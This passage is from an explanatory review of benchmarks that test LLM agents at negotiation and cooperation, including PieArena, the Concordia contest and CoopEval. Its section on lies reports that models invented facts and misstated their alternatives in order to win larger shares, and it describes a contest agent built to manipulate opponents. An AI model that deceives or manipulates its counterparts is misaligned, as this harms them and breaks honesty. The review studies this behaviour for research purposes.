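In Main Street, the negotiators had $200,000 to divide. Students got 39.7% of it across both conditions (95% confidence interval 35.5% to 44.2%), so GPT-5's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 earned about $8,500 more on average with the scaffold, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

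A more serious problem is that every student sold and GPT-5 always bought, so the experiment can't separate GPT-5's skill from any advantage of being the buyer. The buyer has a private reason to want the property, which may make it worth far more to the buyer than a seller would guess. A person playing the buyer might therefore also have got more than half. Role effects can be large, as they were for Qwen3-Max in Liang and Xu's supply chain. A control group of students bargaining with each other over the same property would have shown whether human buyers had the same advantage.

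Hire Talent avoids this problem because students played both roles. The students did slightly better than GPT-5, but their share could plausibly be anywhere from 44.5% to 62.9%. The researchers calculate that the data are about three times as likely if the two sides are equally good as if one is systematically better. They conclude only that there is "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference", which is about right for 40 negotiations.

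It also isn't clear whether the extra teaching helped, since there was no group without it. A student working at home could have asked another chatbot for advice, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

Both samples leave out negotiations that ended without a deal, which were seven of the 89 in Main Street and four of the 55 in Hire Talent. Neither side gains anything when talks fail, so leaving them out doesn't change who came out ahead, but it slightly inflates both sides' average gains.

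### Two copies of a model against two students

The comparison in SnyderMed comes closer to measuring cooperation, because the score is the size of the pie, not how the parties divide it. The 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the largest possible pie. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times without the scaffold and 20 times with it. Without the scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students, and six of the 13 models did significantly worse. With the scaffold, five models did significantly better and none did significantly worse.

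The scaffold has two private steps that run before each message:

- **State tracking.** The model lists the offers so far and estimates what the other side values and which limits it has.
- **Planning.** The model sets a goal for the round and drafts an offer.

Zhu and colleagues named the scaffold after "shared intentionality", the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how people collaborate. But the planning prompt tells the model to secure the highest value for its own side, open with an ambitious offer, and trade low-priority issues for high-priority ones. Students get much the same advice in negotiation courses, so part of any improvement comes from coaching. Of the 12 models tested, state tracking alone significantly helped three, and both steps together helped six.

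These gains look different when failed talks are included. The pie figures below are averages over valid deals only, meaning those in which both sides recorded identical terms within the scenario's limits. The last two columns each give the number of valid deals in 20 attempts.

| Players | Pie, alone | Pie, with scaffold | Valid deals, alone | Valid deals, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 19 | 19 |
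| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% | 20 | 18 |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 19 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 20 | 12 |

By the paper's definition, talks without a valid deal create no pie. If they count as zero, the scaffold raises the average pie for Claude Opus 4.5 from 76% to 90% but lowers it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 52% and for Grok-3 from 81% to 72%. Over all 13 models, the number of valid deals falls from 240 to 222 out of 260, and the average pie barely changes, from 79% to 78%. Some failures may be clerical, for instance if two agents agreed in the chat and then recorded different terms, but these would still leave an employer without a usable contract.

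GPT-5 still leads the students after this correction, at about 91% alone and 92% with the scaffold. This is good evidence that a pair of GPT-5 agents can find mutually beneficial trades at least as well as a pair of trained students, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 finds them as easily with a human partner. When students negotiated with GPT-5 in Hire Talent, the average pie was 51,070 points, but no pairs of students played that scenario, so there is no human baseline.

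### Ranking 13 models

Zhu and colleagues screened 326 models to choose which to rank. Of the 232 that they could run reliably, 149 always walked away from a sale in which the two sides' demands were incompatible. Only 20 of those 149 completed SnyderMed correctly six times in a row. The researchers removed near-duplicates and unstable models, then added some new releases, for a final set of 13. Each model played every other model 12 times per scenario, six times in each role.

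The ranking gives each model a skill score *θ*. When model *i* meets model *j*, its expected share of the pie is

*μ* = logistic(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ + *γx* + *φ*)

where *γx* adjusts for who speaks first, *φ* adjusts for any advantage of the role, and logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). If the adjustments are zero and model *i* is 0.2 ahead, its expected share is logistic(0.2), or about 55%. Unlike Elo ratings, which chess players use, the result doesn't depend on the order of the games, and it uses the size of each share instead of just who won.

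The table shows the average shares for eight of the models without the scaffold, and the pie each created when negotiating with a copy of itself in SnyderMed.

| Model | Share, price only | Share, several issues | Pie with own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 55.7% | 96.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 55.7% | 55.1% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 52.1% | 56.1% | 95.3% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 51.3% | 36.5% | 78.0% |
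| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 49.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.7% | 58.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.7% | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| ERNIE-4.5 (Baidu) | 36.0% | 42.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 is clearly the best at bargaining over a price. Claude Opus 4.5 gets the largest share when there are several issues, but two copies of it create a smaller pie than the students did. GPT-5.2 gets an average share, but two copies of it create a large pie. This comparison is rough because the scenarios differ and two copies of a model may make the same mistakes. Still, a leaderboard based on shares would rank Claude Opus 4.5 well above GPT-5.2 on negotiations with several issues, even though GPT-5.2 may be better at finding joint gains.

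Failed talks don't lower these shares either, because the share is defined only when the talks produce a surplus to divide. ERNIE-4.5 failed to reach a valid deal in 21% of its games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 16%. The share of surplus in TERMS-Bench is a stricter measure because it counts a missed deal as zero.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold helps weaker models catch up. In negotiations over several issues, it raised ERNIE-4.5 from 12th to 7th and Grok-3-mini from 11th to 8th. But across the three scenarios, the shares of two other models in the bottom half fell, GPT-4.1's from 48% to 43% and o4-mini's from 41% to 37%. Since every model had the scaffold in these games, a lower share may only mean that the opponents improved more. This probably explains part of the fall in Claude Opus 4.5's share from 54% to 50%, because the scaffold helped it create a larger pie when it negotiated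 with a copy of itself.

### Lies, sums and reputation

Zhu and colleagues also profiled how the models negotiated. A judge model, GPT-5, read each transcript together with both sides' private instructions and counted lies. Lies included invented facts, such as an absent boss who insists on a lower price, and false statements about one's own BATNA. Many human negotiators would consider the second kind ordinary bluffing. Another judge, GPT-5.2, read the transcript without the private instructions and rated how suitable each side seemed for repeat business. These results are for models without the scaffold:

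| Model | Lies per 100 messages | Own payoff calculated correctly | Final answer in the required format | Reputation (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 40 | 94.6% | 98.8% | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 100% | 100% | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 83.0% | 68.3% | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 64.1 |
| Grok-3 | 16 | 15.3% | 100% | 59.1 |
| Grok-4 | 11 | 93.5% | 100% | 61.2 |
| Grok-3-mini | 6 | 80.6% | 100% | 56.4 |

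The models that lied most got some of the best reputation ratings. The reputation judge has no access to the private facts, so it can't detect a convincing lie. Its rating measures how trustworthy an agent seems after one conversation, which is all a real counterpart could judge by at first.

Negotiators who lied more than their opponents tended to get larger shares of the pie. In 3,270 deals from the scenarios with several issues, one more lie per message than the other side was associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation difference in lying was associated with a share 1.9 points larger, and a one-standard-deviation advantage in reputation with a share 1.8 points smaller. The analysis adjusts for which models were playing, but it doesn't prove that lying increased a negotiator's share, because a hard-fought negotiation might produce both more lies and more lopsided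 deals. It also omits any talks that collapsed because of a lie.

GPT-5 told about 29 lies per 100 messages in Service Quote, the scenario most like Main Street. If it behaved the same way with the students, false claims may explain some of its advantage. They don't seem essential, though, because with the scaffold GPT-5 lied less than half as often in Service Quote and still took 60% of the pie.

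Arithmetic errors had surprisingly little effect on how the pie was split. Grok-3 usually miscalculated its own payoff but still got about half, and differences in accuracy between the two sides were almost unrelated to their shares. The scaffold made some models worse at arithmetic, perhaps because its notes gave them more text to keep track of. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 80% to 57%. The Claude models often got low format scores only because they added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer.

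The two judges are imperfect. On 96 transcripts, GPT-5's lie counts had a correlation of 0.76 with those of two human annotators, but a panel of eight judge models agreed only weakly with one another about lies. In a test for favouritism, GPT judges rated GPT models about 1.3 points higher on reputation than other judges did, although they also counted more lies by GPT models. The 1.3-point difference is slightly larger than GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5, so the order at the top of the reputation ranking could depend on the choice of judge.

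### "AGI-level performance"

An earlier version of PieArena described the results as "AGI-level performance". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The current version instead claims that a representative frontier agent "matches or exceeds this human baseline in our evaluation settings", which is much easier to defend. GPT-5 was roughly level with trained students when negotiating a job offer and did better than them when negotiating over a property, although its role may have helped.

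The students were not experienced negotiators. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz, in which professionals did not significantly outperform students who had some training. This makes the students a reasonable benchmark, but professionals have not yet played these scenarios against GPT-5. The PieArena study also took place at a single institution.

The students knew they were dealing with a chatbot, and each could make only one deal, so neither side could be punished later for bluffing or pushing too hard. In a long business relationship, the other side might discover GPT-5's false claims, and GPT-5 could then lose more than it had gained from them. The students also lost no money if they sold the property too cheaply.

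The scenarios also simplify negotiation by giving each party a formula for its payoffs and an exact BATNA. A real negotiator often has to find out what the client wants and what the alternatives are worth. The researchers list unclear preferences and negotiations among several parties as future work.

### When people write the prompts

At MIT, Vaccaro and others held a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then bargained with each other. Unlike PieArena's participants, who negotiated for themselves, those in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) had to put their strategy into instructions beforehand. The outcome therefore depends on both how well a person briefs an agent and how well the agent bargains. Participants had varying experience with negotiation, AI and computer science, and they gave their agents different styles, including warm and dominant ones.

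The researchers analysed how dominance relates to two kinds of outcome, distributive (claiming value) and integrative (creating it). For each, they ran one analysis on all negotiations and another on only those that reached a deal. The results can differ because a dominant agent may take more of the pie per deal but lose too many deals to gain more overall, as happened to the cunning version of GPT-4 in NegotiationArena. PieArena's rankings by share would favour such an agent.

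### Agents trading real goods

In Anthropic's 2026 experiment *Project Deal*, agents traded real goods on behalf of their owners. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, 69 employees in San Francisco each had a budget of $100 in gift cards. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in the company's Slack without checking back with the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and employees exchanged goods based on one of them. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports more than 500 listed items and just over $4,000 in sales, or about $22 per deal. The stakes were real but low, and all the owners worked for Anthropic. The number of deals also doesn't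 show whether the agents got good prices or missed better trades. PieArena can measure this because it assigns every party its payoffs.

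## The Concordia contest: cooperating with unfamiliar partners in new situations

The Concordia Contest, which ran at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, required entrants to design an agent without knowing who its partners would be or exactly what situation it would face. The organisers wanted to prevent developers from tuning an agent to a negotiation exercise they knew in advance. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Players in the contest could gain at each other's expense, unlike those in LLM-Coordination, which also used unfamiliar partners but gave all players one shared score.

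### A language model as game master

The contest ran on Concordia, Google DeepMind's software for simulating groups of people. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, took the idea from role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which a game master describes the world and decides what happens when the players act. In Concordia, the game master is a language model. A turn works roughly like this:

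1. An agent reads a description of what its character can observe.
2. It writes what the character tries to do, in ordinary words.
3. The game master decides what actually happens and writes it down as an event.
4. The game master updates the quantities that matter in the simulation, such as money or votes. It can reject an impossible action, for instance if a character tries to spend more than it has.
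5. The game master tells each agent what its character would have noticed.

In the contest, another language-model component gave each agent a numerical score based on the events. Each character had its own memories, personality and social position, so a good design had to work for many different characters.

### Five kinds of situation

| Situation | What happens | Why cooperation is difficult |
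|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose which pub to go to. | They prefer different pubs, and some pubs close unexpectedly. |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices. | Both sides gain from a deal, but each wants a better price. |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike. | A successful strike helps everyone, including those who kept working. |
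| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. | Their leaders must also satisfy influential villagers and keep their promises. |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. | Promises made in the talks may not hold in the game. |

The stories also disguise the structure of the games. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, many researchers think such disguises make up for models having read about the famous games in training.

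The strike illustrates the underlying problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five workers each earn 4 coins for a day's work and nothing for a day on strike. If at least four of them strike on the first day, the boss pays everyone 10 coins on the second. Otherwise, the pay stays at 4. If all five strike, each earns 10 coins over the two days, and if nobody does, each earns 8. But a worker who works while the other four strike earns 4 + 10 = 14.

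### Residents and visitors

Smith and colleagues tested each design in two kinds of group. In **resident** mode, copies of the agent outnumber the background players, which can show whether a cooperative group keeps cooperating when somebody uncooperative joins. In **visitor** mode, background players outnumber the agent, which can show whether a newcomer recognises how the others cooperate and adapts to them.

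The organisers based the background players on common patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate. In the development phase, entrants could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. For the final evaluation, the organisers used 14 scenarios and a set of background players that they had kept back. They included some groups of players who offered little chance to cooperate, to test whether agents would notice.

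The new scenarios differed from the public ones in time, place and number of players, but they came from the same five kinds of situation. An agent might face a strike in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar colleagues, but its designer would already have seen that type of dilemma. This is therefore a fairly narrow test of adapting to new situations.

### One small model for every entrant

Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Entrants submitted only the scaffold, and the rules limited how often it could call the model. This kept teams with more money from winning with a stronger model. The contest therefore compared scaffolds, while most of the other tests compare models.

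The agent designs varied widely. The winner, Taehun Cha of Korea University, designed his agent to look for common ground among the other players while still considering its own expected profit. The runner-up's agent first worked out the rules and the other players' aims, then prompted the model to respond as a trusted adviser. The third-place agent rated the potential loss from each possible action on a scale of 0 to 10 and chose the action with the smallest expected loss.

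Other entrants designed their agents around the test's structure. One agent tried to detect copies of itself so it could cooperate with them, which would help in resident mode but hardly matters for cooperating with strangers. It finished 20th out of 26 in the first round.

Smith and colleagues report results for only one model, so they can't show whether the same scaffolds would win with another. They might not, because the prompt that worked best for GPT-4 in LLM-Deliberation worked poorly for GPT-3.5. Entrants also complained that their agents said one thing and did another, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes produced nothing meaningful. Some of the failures probably came from using a small 2024 model, so they are weak evidence about agents built on current ones.

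### Most entries did not clearly beat the baseline

Payoffs in a pub game and a strike aren't directly comparable, so Smith and colleagues rescaled each score:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For example, if a merchant could lose up to 2 coins or gain up to 6, a profit of 1 coin would give (1 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.375, and making no deal would give 0.25.

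The average agent scored 0.426. The highest possible score may depend on partners doing exactly what suits the agent, and a stubborn partner could make it impossible to reach. The average therefore doesn't mean that agents missed more than half of the available joint gains. Smith and colleagues don't report what an ideal player would have scored with the same partners, although Zhang and colleagues did report this for TERMS-Bench.

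The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 15 of these entries did better than the strongest baseline. Smith and colleagues made a more informative comparison, with a ready-made "rational agent", and found that only five entries were significantly better than it. The rest were about as good or worse, despite two months of work on their scaffolds.

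### Rankings change with the rule and the partners

The organisers ranked agents mainly by Elo, a score calculated from pairwise wins and losses. On the usual Elo scale, the first-round leader, MegaMind, would be expected to beat the rational agent about 65% of the time and the runner-up only 52%.

Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents with voting rules, which combine many separate rankings into one. Copeland's method gives an agent a point for every rival it beats in a majority of comparisons. Ranked Pairs starts with the clearest majorities and ignores any later result that contradicts them. Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds a mix of agents that no single rival would beat on average, ranks those agents at the top, and repeats the process with the rest.

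The table shows the five finalists and the rational agent. The first four rank columns come from the first round, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Final, by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 |
| cgcal (Cha's agent) | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 |
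| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 |

In the first round, some agents' positions changed by several places depending on the ranking rule. Under another rule, which counts each run as a separate vote, cgcal came only 13th. Smith and colleagues write that the eventual winner was never among the top five in this round, but it was in the top five in three of their own rankings.

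The Ranked Pairs column may be mislabelled. MegaMind has 25 points under Copeland's method, which means that it beat all 25 rivals. An agent that beats every rival should also finish alone at the top under Ranked Pairs, but MegaMind shares first place. The scores in that column add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores do. The column may therefore show Copeland scores from a different set of comparisons. If so, cgcal drops from second to eighth place because of the different data, not the voting rule.

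A change of partners had a larger effect. In the final, the organisers tested the five finalists and the rational agent with one another. All the ranking methods gave the same top three, with cgcal first. MegaMind fell from first to last by Elo, below the rational agent, although it came fourth under the voting rules. Its scaffold chose a personality to counter its opponents, which may have worked better against the organisers' background players than against other strong entries. The ratings come without error margins, so chance may also have contributed.

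### Which situations were hardest

Agents did poorly in most of the 14 scenarios, but their average score was above half of the maximum in several and nearly 90% in one. The organisers had tagged each kind of situation in advance with the abilities it seemed to require. A requirement for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a separate analysis, persuasion was the main ability that distinguished the best agents from the rational agent.

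Smith and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the contest measures cooperation. This evidence is weak, because there are eight tags for only five kinds of situation. In the published list, only the pub game has the tags for coordination, hidden information and social networks. If every pub scenario kept those tags, a low score there could be due to any of the three. The persuasion tag appears in every situation except haggling, so its apparent effect may mostly reflect a difference between haggling and the other situations. A low score can also mean that the theoretical maximum was harder to reach.

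The contest's main contribution is to change the partners and the situation together, which is closer to what a deployed agent would face than a familiar game with a new partner. Several entrants reported much lower scores in the evaluation than in development, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to the public scenarios. But because partners and settings changed at once, it is hard to tell which change lowered the scores. Running the old scenarios with new partners, and the new scenarios with old partners, would separate the two effects. The organisers also changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted entrants' earlier comparisons.

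### When the game master gets it wrong

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the interpretation of an action written in free text depends entirely on how the designers build the environment. Suppose one agent writes that it asks Rosa to join the strike, and another writes that it gives a speech so moving that Rosa agrees. A well-designed game master would leave the decision to Rosa's agent in both cases. A poorly designed one might record the second attempt as a success, which would reward confident writing instead of persuasion.

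*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) distinguishes simulations for evaluation from those for storytelling, and Concordia supports both. A game master that adds conflict to improve the plot would be poorly suited to evaluation.

Fixed options leave less room for error. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a later set of games for LLM agents, players made no recorded errors in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two possible moves, partly because the program replaced invalid moves with a default. Players' error rates were substantial in the other three games. A game master would probably also process a choice between striking and working more easily than a long speech.

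Researchers can measure how reliable a game master is. *RPGBENCH* (2025) uses automatic checks to find the share of rounds in which a model running a role-playing game makes no rule errors. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict the result of an action from the current state and the rules. Smith and colleagues don't report an error rate for their game master. Random errors would mainly add noise to the ranking, but if the game master consistently favored one style of writing, that could change who wins.

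They also used an LLM to summarise how agents behaved, and its summaries seem too generous. In one haggling game, a merchant said she had paid two coins for each apple, then offered them for one and a half each and finally one and a quarter. If she was telling the truth, she was selling at a loss, but the summary praised her flexibility and called the agreement pragmatic.

### Can an agent win by free-riding?

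Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways. In their general method, it is the share of players in the group who cooperate, but in their account of the contest, it comes from each agent's own returns. The organisers planned to use average returns, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement for entrants, *Cooperative AI Contest*.

The difference matters in the strike example. Suppose the agent is a visitor among four strikers, and then a resident in a group of four copies and one background player who always works. These are the agent's earnings:

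| Agent's policy | As a visitor | As a resident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strike | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never strike | 14 | 8 | 11 |

The agent that always strikes does better in both groups on the share who cooperate, but the free-rider earns more on average. Although resident mode penalises free-riding, because the copies all refuse to strike and nobody gets a raise, the penalty here is too small to change this result. If a successful strike raised the second day's pay to 14 coins, the agent that always strikes would average 14 coins and the free-rider 13.

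The organisers say they designed the payoffs so that defecting usually lowers an agent's own returns. They also acknowledge that the test scenarios offer many opportunities to exploit irrational players. One entrant built an agent to manipulate opponents by repeating and subtly changing their statements. The published rankings don't show whether the leading agents gained from such tactics. Reporting the whole group's earnings next to each agent's own would help to answer that.

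## CoopEval: which rules lead models to cooperate

The Concordia contest embedded its dilemmas in stories, which made it hard to tell why an agent earned what it did. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the payoffs in *CoopEval*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They used four social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to defect although all do better if all cooperate. They changed the rules of these games to see which changes led models to cooperate.

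### The four dilemmas

The **Prisoner's Dilemma** has these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the **Public Goods game**, three players each have 1 point and either keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally. A contributed point therefore returns only half a point to the contributor and gives half a point to each of the others. Each player ends up with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does.

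In the **Traveler's Dilemma**, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a seller who drops to 4 earns 6. The other then does better by naming 3, and the undercutting continues until both are at 2.

In the **Trust Game**, the first player decides whether to invest more money in the second player's business, and the second decides whether to share the returns. Neither knows the other's choice.

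| | Second player shares | Second player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First player invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **First player does not invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

In this game, only the second player always gains by defecting. The first player benefits from investing if the second shares, but should expect a selfish partner to keep everything.

### Why defecting can be the right answer

Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-4o and five newer models. They told each model to maximise its own total points, and they labelled the moves A0 and A1 to avoid naming the game. In a published transcript, Gemini 3 Flash recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma anyway and calculated its expected score. If the model cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*, the score is

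1 + 2*q* − *p*

As in any one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best choice is therefore to defect (*p* = 0).

The five newer models defected in nearly every one-shot game. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the Public Goods game, where it cooperated about a fifth of the time. But its higher rate was not a sign of better cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it recognised the best move and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". An agent told to maximise its own points is following its instructions correctly when it defects in a one-shot dilemma. Its low cooperation rate doesn't show that it couldn't cooperate if cooperation earned it more points, and is weak evidence of how it would behave under other instructions.

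Tewolde and colleagues cite two earlier studies that linked reasoning to defection. Li and Shirado (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. CoopEval did not find this difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was on or off, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, switching off the reasoning would not remove its influence.

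Free-riding also matters when agents share a resource over time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier test, GovSim, in which a small society of LLM agents has to keep a common resource from running out. CoopEval's Public Goods game is a much simpler version of this problem, and the newer models it tested almost never contributed when there were no extra rules. They might still preserve the resource in GovSim, because an agent that will need the resource again has a selfish reason to hold back.

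### Four ways to make cooperation pay

CoopEval adds one of four mechanisms to each game. Each mechanism leaves the original moves available and adds no points from outside the game. The Prisoner's Dilemma above can illustrate all four.

**Repetition.** The same players meet again, and after each round there is an 80% chance of another. They can therefore expect five rounds in total. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates expects 5 × 2 = 10 points. A player who defects from the start gets 3 points once and then 1 point in each of the four remaining rounds, for a total of 7. More generally, if the chance of another round is *δ*, cooperating is at least as good when

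2 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. In CoopEval, players see only the last three rounds, but that is enough. Even three rounds of punishment would cost a defector about 1.95 points on average, compared with the 1 point it gained.

**Reputation.** Players meet a new partner each round and see a record of what that partner did before. The calculation is the same if every later partner punishes a defector. But if only a share *s* of them do so and the rest cooperate regardless, a constant defector expects 3 + 4 × (3 − 2*s*) points, which is less than 10 only if *s* is above 62.5%. A player therefore has reason to cooperate only if it trusts that most strangers will read its record and respond to it.

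A player who punishes a defector by defecting gets a defection on their own record. The next partner can tell whether it was justified only by knowing what the punished player had done earlier. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions of the reputation rule. "Reputation−" shows a player the partner's own past games, and "Reputation+" also shows the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

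**Mediation.** Players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public. A good plan for this game is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table shows one player's points:

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

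Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too. A badly designed mediator could instead cooperate for every player who delegates, which would let a defector take 3 points from each of them.

**Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points:

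| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better move.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players, though repetition and reputation require enough future rounds. For reputation, the strongest version of the result also requires the fuller histories. Universal defection remains stable too, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation. If everyone else ignores the mediator or refuses to sign the contract, no player gains by acting differently alone.

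### Contracts and mediators did best

The researchers had every combination of models play each game three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The reputation rule needed a different arrangement because players change partners under it. The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The rows for single games below show the paper's average payoffs converted to this scale.

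| | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation− | Reputation+ | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% | 83% | 84% |
| Public Goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust Game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% | 81% | 78% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% | 70% | 80% |

In the first two games, these figures are also cooperation rates, because each cooperative move adds the same amount to the group's total. Under repetition and reputation, early rounds count for more because later ones are less likely to happen. The Trust Game figures measure only how often the first player invests. The two players' total is 20 points if the first invests and 8 if not, and the second player's choice only affects how it is divided. The average could therefore be high even if the second player keeps everything.

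Contracts score higher than mediation overall, almost entirely because of the Public Goods game. The two score about the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition beat both in the Trust Game. The ranking nearly reverses in the Stag Hunt, which the researchers added as a check. Hunting the stag together earns each player 5 points in this version. Players averaged almost that much with either form of reputation but only 4.3 with contracts, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B handled contracts badly. Extra rules can apparently hinder cooperation when the players mainly need to trust each other.

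The next table gives each model's own average score over the four dilemmas:

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation− | Reputation+ | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13% | 65% | 20% | 9% | 85% | 114% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9% | 63% | 28% | 15% | 87% | 106% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 33% | 28% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 38% | 27% | 86% | 56% |
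| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 40% | 32% | 58% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 34% | 26% | 24% | 45% |

These scores measure earnings, not cooperation rates, and a model can earn more by exploiting others. GPT-4o scores below zero without a mechanism because it sometimes cooperated with partners that defected. Gemini's scores above 100% with contracts include payments it collected on top of its share of the joint gain. Claude was the other party to some of these contracts, and in the Public Goods game with contracts it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. The margin of error on that figure is very large, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

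In GPT-5.2's assessment of their written reasoning, the models justified most decisions by their own gain. The mechanisms therefore showed that the models can recognise when cooperation benefits them, which the one-shot games could not show, but they provide little evidence that the models care about their partners' results.

### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Repetition and reputation both rely on future punishment, but scores fell from 59% to 32% or less when partners changed. The models cooperated less with a new partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Apart from Gemini, they also often defected in the first round of the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, at rates of 50% to 100%. A few early defections can then spread, because each one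 gives the next partner a reason to defect.

Giving players more information didn't help either. Reputation+ gives them enough to tell punishment from exploitation, but it produced less cooperation than Reputation−. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the longer histories may act as clutter. He also points out that the agents had no way to agree on what counts as a good reputation, so a version with a stated norm might do better.

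In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Reputation−, the cooperation rate fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. This conflicts with the theory, since a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. With Reputation+, the rates were 47%, 36% and 41%, so the pattern is less clear than the researchers' summary implies. Even so, the models do not seem to have weighed future rounds as the calculation above assumes.

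### The agents had to design the rules

Under mediation and contracts, each agent had the extra task of proposing a mediator or contract and voting on the proposals. The game used the most popular one, but a contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

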